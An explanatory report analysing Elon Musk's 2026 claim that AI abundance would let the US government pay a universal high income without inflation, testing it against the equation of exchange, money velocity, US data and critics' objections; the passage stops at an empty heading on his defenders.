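# Musk's claim that AI abundance would make a universal high income non-inflationary

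## What did Musk claim, and when?

In April 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, wrote on X, his social network, that “Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government” was the best way to handle the unemployment that AI causes. He predicted that “there will not be inflation”, because what AI and robots make would be “far in excess of the increase in the money supply”. Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* quoted the two-sentence post in full and noted that Musk had pinned it to the top of his account. He posted it at 12:05 a.m. on Friday 17 April in Washington, when it was still 16 April in California. The Washington Times (2026) reported that it had more than 32 million views within hours.

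Musk made three claims in those two sentences. He forecast that AI will put people out of work. He called federal checks the best remedy, without naming the others. And he argued that the checks will not raise prices, because output will grow faster than the money supply. This report is about the third claim, which depends little on the other two. The checks might or might not cause inflation, whether AI destroys few jobs or most of them.

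### The terms

Inflation is a rise in the general price level, meaning the average price of what people buy. If a typical basket of goods costs $100 one year and $104 the next, inflation is 4 percent. If the basket costs $106 the year after, prices are still rising, but only by about 2 percent, and economists call that slowdown disinflation. Deflation is a fall in the price level, as when the basket drops from $106 to $105. Musk has not always distinguished disinflation from deflation. Colliander (2026), in *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare*, reported his warning of “massive disinflation” in a passage about falling prices.

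The money supply is the stock of money the public holds. The usual US measure, M2, counts cash, bank deposits and similar balances. The federal government can spend more without adding to the money supply if it raises the extra money by taxing the public or borrowing from it.

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, usually enough to cover basic needs. Andrew Yang popularized the idea in the US during his 2020 run for the Democratic presidential nomination. Universal high income (UHI) is Musk's term for a payment large enough to live well on without working. According to Fox Business, UBI supports people while they keep working, whereas many people who promote UHI expect the need to work to end. A comfortable life costs several times as much as subsistence, so Musk's claim that the payments wouldn't cause inflation has to hold for much larger payments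 than a UBI.

### What he left out

Musk gave no amount. "High" could mean $40,000 a year or $150,000, which would require very different amounts of extra output. He gave no start date either, though he has elsewhere forecast that output would overtake money within about three years. When he repeated the idea in July, *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026) found no dollar figure, eligibility rules, funding mechanism, timetable or draft law. Barrington also pointed out that the Treasury cannot simply start mailing everybody money.

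Musk did not say whether anyone would create new money to pay for the checks, or who, which is the most awkward omission for a claim about inflation. Checks funded by taxes move dollars from some people to others, while checks funded by newly created money add dollars to the total. Musk compared output with “the increase in the money supply”, so he seems to have had new money in mind. But he did not write that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would create it, and he did not rule out funding the checks through taxes, borrowing or public stakes in AI companies.

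### From “no inflation” to deflation

In November 2025, some months before he proposed the checks, Musk said at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum that AI would make money "irrelevant" and work "optional", according to *Elon Musk, Richest Person in the World* (Shibu, 2025). His April post made the more modest claim that the government could hand out more money without driving up prices, which assumes that money still exists and people still need it.

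By June Musk was predicting that prices would fall. On 11 June Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who chairs the XPrize Foundation, posted a clip of a conversation with Musk, who expected AI and robots to make so much that “they’ll run out of things to do for humans”. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future*, explained that deflation results because the output of goods and services exceeds the supply of money. In Rogelberg's account the money supply does not grow at all, because robots do the work that people used to do for wages. In April, by contrast, Musk had argued that the money supply would grow but output would grow faster.

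On 20 June Musk raised the checks again in a reply on X to Vice President JD Vance. "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury," he wrote, in what The American Bazaar described as a discussion of government oversight of AI. He added that the country could end up with deflation instead of inflation. Lenta.ru's *Маск придумал способ защититься от дефляции* (2026), a Russian report from the next day, gave his condition that inflation is no threat provided that output grows faster than the stock of money. Its headline credits Musk with a way to protect against deflation. In April the checks were a remedy for unemployment that would work without causing inflation, but by June at least one newsroom had understood them as a remedy for falling prices too.

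The fullest version appeared on 23 July in The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, based on a 90-minute interview at a Tesla factory in Texas. Musk said governments should simply “issue people cheques”, because machines will supply goods and services without limit and deflation will be a bigger problem than inflation. He also said he was fine with paying “trillions in tax”, but did not say whether that money would fund the checks. If it did, the checks need not add to the money supply, and he would not need to argue that output will grow faster than the money supply.

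The step from "no inflation" to deflation is smaller than it looks, since Musk's April wording already pointed that way. He supposes that prices depend on how fast output grows relative to money, and if output grows much faster, prices should fall. But deflation is a stronger claim than "no inflation," because output would have to do more than keep pace with the money the checks add. It would have to grow fast enough to lower prices even while the government sends everyone enough to live well on. Prices have been rising instead, and Barrington, writing in September, put the latest increase in US consumer prices at 3.4 percent.

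### The autumn remarks

On 29 September, Musk spoke to reporters at the White House beside President Donald Trump. He said the most likely result of AI and humanoid robots was an “age of abundance” in which people receive a high income rather than a basic one. Stanciuc (2026), in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*, reported that Musk promised everyone in the world better medical care than his own. When a reporter objected that people without a job would not get it, Musk replied that jobs were going to change, as they always had. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*, took him to mean that jobs would evolve rather than disappear. That weakens the case for the checks he had proposed in April as a remedy for mass unemployment, but it does not affect his argument about prices.

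On a podcast released on 20 October, Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that only AI and robots could solve the national debt. Allen (2026), in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, reported that leading DOGE, the Trump administration's 2025 drive to cut federal spending, had convinced Musk that the government would never solve the problem through cuts. He had made the same argument about debt the previous December, as Stan (2026) noted in *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt*. So he expects the same future growth both to rescue the federal budget and to absorb a very large new federal payment. He may be right that it could do both, but he has not shown the calculation.

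The podcast also contains Musk's closest approach to an estimate of the abundance itself. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited and fairly loose Chinese rendering, Musk guessed that AI working only through computers would raise the world's output of goods and services by 20 to 30 percent, or about $30 trillion a year. He expected explosive growth only once AI has robot bodies and can work on physical things. If robots could also go into space and build something like a mass driver on the Moon (a machine that launches cargo without rockets), he thought the economy might reach a million times its present size. His inflation claim therefore depends much more on robots than on chatbots, and he has a commercial interest in robots. He wants Tesla's Optimus humanoid to account for 80 percent of the company's value, though Rogelberg reported that its production had already been delayed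 several times by June.

Musk also told Isaacson that conventional money would lose its importance and that power, mass and energy would become the measure of value. Lenta.ru's *Маск предрек неважность денег* (2026) reported the remark the next day. The most recent report is much gloomier. On 7 December, bankingnews.gr's *«Βόμβα» Musk* (2026), a Greek article, reported that he had warned that debt could bring down American society and had again predicted that energy would replace the dollar.

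### Why send checks if money will not matter?

"Money won't matter in 2036," Musk told The Economist in July, as quoted by Techeconomy. He reasoned that people want money for goods and services, so nobody will need it if machines provide more of both than anyone could consume. In the same interview, he called for the Treasury to send people money, which is odd if he expects money to stop mattering.

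The most charitable reading is that the checks are meant for a transition. People would lose their wages to AI before machines made everything plentiful, perhaps long before, and would still have rent to pay. Musk has not put it in those words, but he told The Economist that redistribution might be necessary once people are without jobs. Barrington likewise read the checks as conditional on AI doing away with much of the need for human labor.

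A less charitable reading stays closer to The Economist's summary, in which the government may as well send out checks because dollars will soon be pointless. That reading leaves nothing to test, because the price level hardly matters if nobody needs money to get anything. The inflation claim has content only for the years of transition, when output has grown a good deal but people still compete with dollars for whatever remains scarce. It is also hardest to defend for those years, because Musk cannot yet appeal to unlimited supply.

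Musk has also conflated deflation with money losing value. In June, Diamandis asked him whether money would start to have less value just as he was becoming a multi-trillionaire, and Rogelberg quotes him as answering, “Yeah, pretty much”. But when prices fall, each dollar buys more. Perhaps Musk meant that people will have less use for money, which is compatible with falling prices. Even so, someone who expects deflation should expect cash to be a good thing to hold, at least while people still want it.

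### The earlier Musk

Musk's economic views sounded different a year before the April post. While running DOGE, he repeatedly praised Milton Friedman, the American economist who did most to spread monetarism, the view that inflation comes from money growing faster than output. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, welcomed the praise and collected some of the posts in *Elon Musk, the accidental monetarist?* Musk called Friedman “spot on” about government spending and “the best” for having said that inflation is made in Washington because only Washington can create money. He also endorsed Friedman's attack on the idea of a free lunch.

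The payments discussed in early 2025 were to be funded by cuts to other federal spending, not by AI abundance. In February 2025 Trump floated the idea of returning a fifth of DOGE's savings to the public, but no such law passed. Barrington recounts that the plan promised up to $5,000 per taxpaying household if DOGE reached its original target of $2 trillion in cuts, and that Musk said he would check with the president.

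Musk's April post relies on the same monetarist rule he used before. In 2025 he applied it to a government that had created a great deal of money, and in 2026 he applied it to an economy that he expects to produce a great deal more. Only his forecast of output has changed. According to the IEA essay, M2 grew by 26 percent in the year to February 2021, which is about the same percentage that Musk, in October, expected AI without robots to add to world output in total.

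Musk's claim no longer includes his distrust of Washington. It requires someone to keep the money supply growing more slowly than output every year, even though voters receiving checks would presumably want larger ones. Musk has not said who would do this. Allen reported that Musk told Isaacson in October that, with a few exceptions, nobody in authority in the federal government wants to reduce spending.

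## If output grows faster than money, must prices hold steady?

Not always, because prices also depend on how often people spend each dollar. Suppose an island has $100 in circulation and its bakers sell 50 loaves a year at $4 each. The islanders spend $200 a year with only $100 of money, so they spend the average dollar twice. Economists call that number velocity, and they relate it to the other three quantities in the equation of exchange:

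MV = PY

M is the money supply, V is velocity, P is the price level and Y is real output, the quantity of goods and services produced in a year. On the island, 100 × 2 = 4 × 50. In US data, PY is nominal GDP, the value of a year's output at current prices, and M is usually M2.

When the changes are small, the percentages simply add up:

money growth + velocity growth = inflation + output growth

Tully (2022), in *Inflation jumps 8.5% to a 40-year high*, rearranges the same formula so that inflation equals money growth plus velocity growth minus GDP growth. If money grows by 6 percent and output by 2 percent while velocity stays constant, prices rise by about 4 percent. If output grows by 8 percent instead, prices fall by about 2 percent. This is Musk's argument, and it is correct if velocity is fixed.

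### Accounting and theory

Nobody can refute the equation of exchange, because velocity is not measured independently. Statisticians calculate it by dividing nominal GDP by the money supply, so the two sides of the equation are always equal. Steve Hanke, a monetarist at Johns Hopkins University, told Tully that the quantity theory of money is “the truth, an identity”, and also that it has matched American inflation perfectly since 1960. But an identity would match any inflation rate, so Hanke needs a view about velocity to predict one.

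The theory starts with the assumption that velocity is constant, or at least predictable, which Milton Friedman made explicitly. Bordo (2026), in *The Future of Monetarism after Milton Friedman*, identifies a stable long-run demand for money as the core of Friedman's theory. Friedman thought the amount of money people want to hold depends mainly on their wealth, their long-run income and the returns on other assets. If that relationship is stable and market forces determine output, the money supply determines the price level.

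It worked less well as a guide to policy. In the 1970s Congress required the Federal Reserve to set targets for money growth. Financial innovation and deregulation then changed how much money people wanted to hold, and the Fed missed its targets badly. Bordo recounts that Friedman, the economist Musk admires most, wrongly predicted in the mid-1980s that high inflation would return, and that central banks went back to setting policy through interest rates. *A Return to Monetarism?*, an article on the economist Nouriel Roubini's website, also attributes the Fed's near-silence about money today to unstable money demand. Friedman's forecast was wrong because money demand had changed, and Musk's argument leaves money demand out.

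### What has to outgrow what?

Musk has stated his condition in several ways that are not equivalent. Read literally, the April post compares a year's total output with one year's increase in the money supply.

The US already meets that condition easily. In late October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *US Money Supply Is Growing at Its Fastest Pace Since May 2022* (2026) put money growth at 5.7 percent over the year. M2 had bottomed out at $20.6 trillion a couple of years earlier, according to FXStreet (2025), so it grew by at least $1.2 trillion and probably nearer $1.3 trillion. The country produces more than $30 trillion of goods and services a year, over twenty times as much. Yet the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows the prices of what Americans buy rising at an annual rate of 2.7 percent.

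The literal condition is weak. It requires PY to be larger than the increase in M. Dividing both sides by M shows that money must grow by less than V, the ratio of PY to M. US output is worth about 1.4 times M2, so the condition holds whenever money grows by less than about 140 percent a year. The US met it in the year to February 2021, when M2 grew by 26 percent, shortly before the highest inflation in forty years.

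Musk evidently means that output must grow faster than the money supply. Fox Business' *Musk says AI and robotics are 'only' things that can solve massive...* covers a late-2025 podcast in which he told the host, Nikhil Kamath, that deficits of about $2 trillion were increasing the money supply and that output had to be “more than that” to avoid inflation. Output was already about fifteen times that, but Musk said the US was “not there yet”. His three-year forecast on the same podcast was that *growth* in output would overtake *growth* in the money supply, which is the comparison he needs.

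Musk had combined the two conditions in a single sentence earlier that year. MacCulloch (2025), in *Would Elon Musk get a fail in Monetary Economics by Milton Friedman?*, quotes him as saying, with Trump beside him, that there is no inflation provided "the economy grows faster than the money supply" and output "exceeds the increase in the money supply". The first condition is demanding, but the second allows the money supply to double.

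The June post comes closer. According to *La audaz propuesta de Musk para evitar la inflación* (2026), from RT en Español, the Russian state broadcaster's Spanish service, Musk wrote that there would be no inflation as long as the increase in goods and services exceeded the increase in money. He now compares two increases, but they must be measured in percentages. If output and M2 each rose by $1.3 trillion, output would grow about 4 percent and money 5.7 percent. At constant velocity, prices would rise roughly 1.5 percent.

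The condition is no longer trivial when both sides are percentages. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that real output grew at an annual rate of 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth in the following quarter at 2.1 percent. Growth in the next two quarters was 2.2 and 4.3 percent. Over the four quarters, output grew by about 2.2 percent and money by 5.7 percent, so the US currently fails Musk's test. At constant velocity, those figures imply inflation of about 3.4 percent, the same as the rise in consumer prices that Barrington reported in September. The exact match is a coincidence, since consumer prices cover only part of GDP and money growth usually takes a year or more to affect prices. But the US is at least failing this version of the test while prices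 are rising.

In July Musk offered a definition. Mises Institute's *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?* quotes him telling The Economist that “inflation is simply the ratio of money to goods and services”. The equation of exchange rearranges to M/Y = P/V, so his ratio is the price level divided by velocity. It isn't inflation, because a country can have a high ratio of money to goods and perfectly steady prices. But if velocity is constant, the ratio and the price level rise and fall together, and inflation is the rate at which the ratio grows. That brings him back to comparing growth rates. (On Kamath's podcast he had the ratio upside down, as goods and services over the *change* in the money supply.)

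Musk gave this definition after his interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, objected that printing money causes inflation. He first answered that such things would not be relevant in the future, then defended himself with one of the oldest theories in economics. Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* makes a similar mistake when it says the textbook rule about printing money “quietly breaks” in his scenario. Musk's argument depends on that rule continuing to hold and on Y being very large.

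### Output up elevenfold

In July, Musk gave the example of output rising 1,000 percent, to eleven times its previous level. He said that if the government creates money more slowly than that, “you will actually have deflation”, and he called this “just a statement of fact”. He did not say how much money the government would create, so suppose that the money supply rises fivefold.

Adding and subtracting percentages doesn't work for changes this large. Money would be up 400 percent and output up 1,000 percent, so subtraction would give inflation of minus 600 percent, but prices cannot fall by more than 100 percent. The exact method is to multiply the ratio of new to old money by the same ratio for velocity, then divide by the ratio for output. At constant velocity, that is 5 ÷ 11, or about 0.45, so prices would fall by about 55 percent.

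| Velocity | Total spending | Output | Price level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 2.5 times as much | 11 times as much | Falls 77% |
| Stays the same | 5 times as much | 11 times as much | Falls 55% |
| Doubles | 10 times as much | 11 times as much | Falls 9% |
| Triples | 15 times as much | 11 times as much | Rises 36% |

Output grows much faster than money in every row, but prices rise in the last one. The claim Musk called a fact is therefore true only if velocity stays below 2.2 times its starting level.

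US velocity has changed a lot before. M2 velocity fell by about half between 1997 and 2020, according to *Money Supply and Inflation (2026)*, a blog post that tests monetarism on American data. But a doubling from today's 1.4 would take it well past its 1997 peak of about 2.2. A tripling has no precedent in the modern US. Rises that large happen in hyperinflations, when people spend their wages within hours of receiving them. If output rose elevenfold and money only fivefold, Musk would probably be right about prices.

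Musk's margin for error shrinks quickly if output grows less than he expects. If output doubles while money rises by 80 percent, a rise in velocity of about 11 percent would cancel the fall in prices. US velocity has moved by more than that within a few years.

### Why people spend money faster or slower

A velocity of 1.4 means the public holds enough M2 to buy about eight and a half months of the country's output. People spend less when they want to hold more money than they have, which lowers velocity, and they spend the excess when they want to hold less. Spending only passes the money to someone else, so the public as a whole can't get rid of it and can only bid up prices or buy more output.

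The Mises Institute, which promotes the free-market Austrian school of economics, responded to Musk's July remarks by agreeing that more output lowers prices and more money raises them, other things being equal. But it argued that he ignores the demand for cash balances, which also affects what money is worth. This is correct, and it is the right objection to someone who claims to be stating a fact, but it doesn't show that Musk is wrong about the direction of prices. The Institute also argued that a more productive economy has more opportunities for trade and so makes money more essential. If so, people would want to hold more of it, velocity would fall, and deflation would be more likely. That argument weakens Musk's prediction that money will become irrelevant but supports his prediction about prices.

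Interest rates affect velocity because cash and checking accounts pay little or nothing. People keep less money in them when Treasury bills pay 5 percent than when bills pay almost nothing. Musk expects interest rates to drift toward zero eventually, according to the Miami Herald, and that would tend to lower velocity and hold prices down.

People who expect prices to fall have a reason to wait, since their dollars will buy more next year, while people who expect prices to rise have a reason to buy now, which helps push prices up. Musk's statement that "Money won't matter in 2036" could therefore work against his argument. Anyone who believed it would want to spend their savings before 2036 on things that will still be scarce, such as land. If enough people did that, velocity would rise during the years when he says the checks wouldn't cause inflation.

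People also hold money as a precaution. *The Rise and Fall of M2 (2023)*, from the St. Louis Fed, cites research on the extra money that firms and individuals held for this reason during the pandemic. AI layoffs might lead people to do the same. But a guaranteed income large enough to live well on would remove much of the reason to hold extra money, so the policy itself might raise velocity. No country has tried such a policy, so nobody knows by how much.

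Prices also depend on who gets the new money. Mises Institute commentary on Musk's earlier remarks about inflation stresses that the first people to receive new money also spend it first, and that their spending raises demand and then prices. A bank that sells a bond to the Fed may do nothing with the proceeds, while a laid-off driver with rent due will spend a check within the month.

Cochrane (2022) uses two thought experiments to argue that the equation of exchange misses this difference. In the first, M2 grows by $5 trillion only because the Fed buys $5 trillion of Treasury securities, with no government deficit. MV = PY predicts the same inflation as if the government had given the money away, which he finds hard to believe. In the second, the Treasury instead sends everyone shares in a new mutual fund that holds its securities. M2 wouldn't count those shares, but people would still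 feel richer and could sell them to go shopping. Velocity would differ between the two cases, as a defender of the equation can reply, but that means one can't forecast prices from money and output alone. Musk's checks would be a gift, which Cochrane thinks is more likely to cause inflation than a bond purchase.

### The United States from 2008 to 2019

The years after the 2008 financial crisis are the natural test of whether velocity is stable. The Fed bought trillions of dollars of bonds with newly created money, and the monetary base (currency plus the reserves that banks keep at the Fed) more than quadrupled between 2008 and 2014. Many people predicted high inflation, but according to *Monetary policy is not about interest rates, it's about the money supply* (Hanke and Greenwood, 2025), it averaged only 1.8 percent a year from 2010 to 2019.

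They regard the decade as a success for monetarism because M2, the measure of money they think matters, grew by a steady 5.8 percent a year. In the interview with Tully, Hanke compared the economy to a bathtub. The Fed opened the tap after 2008, but commercial banks cut their lending, so little water came in. That water left through two drains, economic growth and people's demand to hold money.

The second drain was large. Output grew by a little over 2 percent a year in that decade, so at constant velocity, money growth of 5.8 percent would have meant inflation of about 3.5 percent. Actual inflation was about half that, which means velocity fell by around 1.7 percent a year, or about a sixth over the decade. The public's growing demand for money absorbed nearly as much of the new money as rising prices did. Hanke and Greenwood are right that M2 was a better guide than the monetary base,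 but the constant-velocity rule still predicted about twice the actual inflation.

Money outgrew output in the 2010s and inflation stayed low, but the public wanted to hold that money. It doesn't follow that the same amount would have been harmless if it had arrived as checks. Interest rates were near zero for most of the decade, so people lost little by holding money. The Fed's purchases were also swaps, in which each seller gave up a bond for a deposit and ended up no richer. And the Fed was responding to events, which can hide the link between money and inflation. *Whither monetarism* (Sumner, 2022) explains this with what Friedman called the thermostat problem. A good thermostat burns more fuel on cold days to keep the house at the same temperature, so fuel use and indoor temperature appear unrelated. Similarly, a central bank that supplies extra money whenever people want to hold more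 can keep inflation steady while money growth varies widely.

The thermostat also helps explain why simple tests of monetarism come out so badly. *Money Supply and Inflation* compared M2 growth with inflation in 791 months from 1960 to 2025 and found almost no correlation (−0.06). But the growth version of Musk's claim predicts that inflation follows money growth *in excess of* output growth. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) ran that comparison over 14 years of data and found a correlation of 0.92, with each extra point of excess money growth accompanied by 0.95 points of inflation.

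The size of the change matters too. The St. Louis Fed's *Does Growth in the Money Supply Predict U.S. Inflation?* (2026) found that money growth is usually a poor predictor of inflation but a useful signal when it moves far outside its historical range. *Monetary aggregates and inflation* found that faster money growth makes a shift into a period of high inflation more likely. If the government paid everyone a high income with new money, money growth would probably be far outside its historical range, so the low inflation of the 2010s would be a poor guide to the effect on prices.

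Some monetarists think they can make velocity predictable by measuring money better. M2 counts a dollar in a savings account the same as a dollar in cash, though people use them differently. A Divisia index gives more weight to the kinds of money that people give up interest to hold. Bordo and John Duca used a broad index of this kind and found a stable long-run relationship for velocity from 1984 to 2023, after allowing for changes in finance and regulation. Given actual money growth, their model implies nominal GDP growth of 6.3 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2025, compared with an actual rate of 5.3 percent. That is fairly close, but the difference of one percentage point is half the Fed's inflation target, and the relationship comes from an economy in which most people lived on wages.

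Musk has not said which measure of money he means, and the choice can change whether output is growing faster than money. Romanchuk (2026), in *What’s Up With Money?*, points out that the monetary base has shrunk for most of the time since mid-2024, while M2 has grown quickly and core inflation (which leaves out food and energy) has hardly moved. The US already passes Musk's test if money means the monetary base, because output has grown and the base has not, but it fails if money means M2.

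### The version that holds

Friedman's rule for stable prices accounted for velocity, which Musk leaves out. As Bordo describes the rule, the Fed should let the money supply grow by enough to finance real growth, adjusted for the long-run trend in velocity. If output grows by 10 percent a year and velocity rises by 2 percent, money can grow by about 8 percent without raising prices. If velocity falls by 2 percent, money can grow by about 12 percent.

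Musk's claim is valid when it accounts for velocity. If output grows by a larger percentage than money and velocity combined, the general price level falls, and if the two percentages are equal, it stays the same. His shorter version, which compares output only with money, is valid if velocity does not rise. His April wording, taken literally, is not valid.

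## How did economists and others answer him?

Most of those who answered Musk disagreed with him, but many were not economists, and several objected to the checks rather than to his claim about prices. Fox Business reported that “many economists” disagreed but named only one, Sanjeev Sanyal, formerly the top economic adviser to India's finance minister. The other critic it cited, Pratyush Rai, who runs a company called Merlin AI, objected that everyone with a high-income check would compete for the same houses, land and schools. The only supporter it cited was Andrew Yang, who wrote that AI “will wind up funding universal income” and that he wanted this to happen as soon as possible.

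Yang did not endorse Musk's claim about inflation. Checks funded by AI, presumably through taxes on the companies that profit from it, would not depend on that claim.

### Sanyal on money and demand

Sanyal expects AI to displace workers at first and then create new jobs, as earlier technologies did. On prices, he wrote that AI and robots would not produce goods and services “in excess of money or demand”. He defended the claim about demand but not the one about money.

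Business Today's *Elon Musk's universal high income will bankrupt any nation* (2026) quoted Sanyal's argument that Musk assumes a finite number of jobs and a finite set of things that consumers want. By that logic, Sanyal said, there should be no jobs or inflation today, because people already have more than the richest person in 1800 could have imagined. Sanyal is right that wants keep growing, and this is a good reply to Musk's later prediction that machines will run out of things to do for humans.

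The argument that people's wants are unlimited is a weaker reply to the April post, because wants affect prices only when people spend money on them. On the island, people spend $200 a year on 50 loaves at $4 each. If the bakers start making 500 loaves and the islanders still spend $200, the average price falls to 40 cents. Unlimited wants mean that all 500 loaves sell, but they don't keep the price at $4.

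Sanyal needed a reason to think that money will keep up with output. Output has grown enormously over the last two centuries, and the twentieth century still had plenty of inflation, which gives him some support. But American prices were lower in 1900 than in 1800, even though output had grown many times over, so the comparison with 1800 can't show that abundance and falling prices can't occur together.

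Sanyal was also more certain than his own argument allows. Pavithran reports in *‘Best way’ to handle mass AI layoffs* that Sanyal said nobody can accurately predict the full impact of AI, just as nobody in the nineteenth century could foresee the effects of electricity. He concluded that flexible economies, with easy insolvency and active capital markets, do better than planned ones. That may be so, but if AI's effects are that hard to foresee, he can't be sure that output won't outgrow money.

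### Would the checks bankrupt the government?

Sanyal also said that a universal high income would “bankrupt any government that attempts it”. He attributed this to the same mistake about finite wants but did not explain the connection. One possible link is that people judge a "high" income by what others around them have.

Karl Widerquist, a longtime advocate of basic income, and Jack Rossbach of Georgetown University in Qatar calculated the cost of a UBI just large enough to end official poverty. Widerquist's *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* puts it at 2.67 percent of GDP, down from over 9 percent half a century ago. The official poverty line rises with prices but not with living standards, so as the economy grows, bringing everyone up to it takes a smaller share of GDP. But if people expect a high income to rise as fast as output, it will take the same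 share of GDP however rich the country becomes.

Even then, an expensive program need not bankrupt a government. Greece and Italy could run out of money because they use the euro and can't create it on their own. The US government borrows in dollars, which the Federal Reserve can create, so it never has to miss a payment for lack of dollars. Taken literally, Sanyal's claim is wrong about any government that borrows in a currency its own central bank issues.

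Such a government can still lose control of prices or borrowing costs. If taxes don't cover the checks and the Treasury borrows the difference from the public, lenders may demand higher interest, which adds to the next year's deficit. If the Fed creates money to hold interest rates down, total spending is likely to rise, and prices will rise with it unless output keeps up. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* paired Sanyal's objection with an International Monetary Fund warning that high public debt was making economies more fragile.

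Steve Hanke, the monetarist who compared the economy to a bathtub, argued in 2019 that issuing its own currency doesn't protect a government. He was attacking modern monetary theory, whose supporters think such governments can spend much more than most economists believe. In *Steve Hanke*, an interview for McAlvany (2019), he said that a massive government deficit lies behind every hyperinflation. This is a better warning about Musk's checks than the word "bankrupt", though a deficit doesn't have to end in hyperinflation.

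Cochrane works with a theory that makes the connection between deficits and prices explicit. In its simplest form, the fiscal theory of the price level has one equation:

B / P = S

B is government debt in dollars, P is the price level, and S is the present value, after inflation, of the surpluses people expect the government to run. A surplus here is taxes minus all spending except interest. Suppose B and S are both $30 trillion and P is 1. If the government then announces checks without new taxes and S falls to $20 trillion, P has to rise to 1.5. Bondholders get every dollar they were promised, but each dollar buys a third less.

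Economists dispute how well this theory explains actual inflation. Under it, though, Sanyal would have to show that the checks would cost more than an AI boom would add to expected tax revenue. If the boom added more than the checks cost, S would go up and prices would fall. He gave no reason to think the checks would cost more.

Ryan Bourne, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, calculated in *Debatable* (2026) that giving every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, about half the federal budget. Musk's payment would have to be several times larger. Bourne called mass unemployment combined with astronomical national income “speculative” and saw little point in debating a new entitlement that the country can't currently afford. That is a fair objection to starting the checks now, but it doesn't show that they would be inflationary if the income did arrive.

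Semafor ran Bourne's reply beside a proposal for an “AI Dividend” funded by a tax on AI use and by public stakes in AI companies. The payments would begin automatically once the economy hit certain triggers. That answers part of Bourne's complaint, because the government could pass the law now without paying for it until then.

Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania who has studied basic income, told Fortune she worried that people who benefit from AI would ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. Rogelberg cited her in an article about Musk's views on money. Marinescu was talking about redistribution, but her worry also matters for inflation, because a government that has promised the checks and can't raise taxes has to borrow or create money.

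### Hanke on the cost of abundance

Hanke's criticism is awkward for Musk because the two share a theory. Under the monetarist rule, which Fortune (2023) attributed to Hanke among others, deflation is possible in the economy Musk predicts. But output growth alone doesn't guarantee it, because the money supply could grow faster.

Hanke has publicly disagreed with the AI optimists about output. He told Business Insider, as TechSpot reported, that businesses would not replace everyone with AI because it would cost more than employing people. He blamed the belief in almost costless AI on “a good dose of idiotic economic reasoning”. He said AI needs huge amounts of water, power and physical capital and, unlike most software, costs money every time someone uses it. He had already told Fortune (2026) in April that AI “didn’t deliver”.

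He is right that AI is not free, and some of the cost falls on people who don't use it. Fortune reported that consumer electricity prices had risen 4.6 percent in a year, partly because of demand from data centers. The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that electricity costs would add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to inflation over the next couple of years.

But Musk's claim about inflation doesn't require AI to be free. Railways and power stations were expensive, yet they raised output because they produced far more than they used up. Hanke would need to show that AI can't do the same, and a large electricity bill isn't enough to show that. His comparison with wages could also go out of date quickly, because the cost of a given task changes as models become more capable. TechSpot supported him with reports that companies such as Ford and Klarna had rehired workers after the systems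 that replaced them did worse. Those companies were judging earlier systems, so their experience is weak evidence of what AI will be able to do in five years.

Hanke has a much better case against Musk's talk of money becoming irrelevant. As long as AI uses scarce electricity and equipment, people will need some way to decide who gets them, and prices do that. The general price level could still fall substantially.

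### Would people stop working?

*Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, concedes more to Musk than most of the criticism does. It calls him “almost certainly right” that AI will put downward pressure on prices. But it objects that unconditional cash leads people to work less, or to stop altogether if the payments are generous enough, so the checks would cause the joblessness they are supposed to relieve. The article doesn't connect this to inflation, but if people produce less and spend the same amount, prices rise.

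Some evidence suggests that small payments lead people to work less. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, funded a study that gave low-income people $1,000 a month for three years. The study found that recipients worked slightly less, according to the blogger Mike Shedlock in MishTalk's *Elon Musk Backs Universal High Income Fearing AI Will Take Every Job*. Bourne likewise reported that people in US trials worked less and had more leisure. A permanent payment several times as large would probably have a bigger effect, though nobody has tried one.

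Reason goes too far when it describes the policy as paying people not to work. A universal check goes to people with jobs as well, and Widerquist points out that nobody loses it by earning more. It makes work less necessary, but it doesn't penalize work in the way that a benefit does if it stops when the recipient finds a job. (Taxes to fund the checks might.)

The effect on prices depends on how much of the work people still do. As a rough rule, the percentage fall in output equals the percentage fall in hours worked times labor's share of income. That share is around 60 percent in the US, so if people worked 10 percent fewer hours, output would fall by about 6 percent. If total spending stayed the same, prices would rise by a little over 6 percent. If machines did nearly everything and labor's share were 5 percent, the same cut in hours would reduce output by only half a percent. Reason's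 objection therefore has almost no bearing on inflation in the economy Musk predicts.

It matters much more during a transition, when people still do a lot of the work. Reason's main concern is this period, because workers would have to find new jobs as AI took over their old ones, and many might stay home instead. Some would be leaving jobs that employers no longer needed to fill, which would reduce output only slightly. But electricians would get the checks too, and if enough of them cut their hours, power lines and data centers would take longer to build, delaying the abundance that is supposed to keep prices down. The effect on the price level would be limited, since people can cut their hours only so far, but it would come before that abundance arrived.

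Reason expects people to remain employable even when AI surpasses them at every task, partly because people value human company. If that is right, labor's share may stay large, and the objection will hold for much longer. On this point, Musk's claim about prices depends on his forecast about jobs, and it becomes more plausible as machines take over more work.

### Who defended him?

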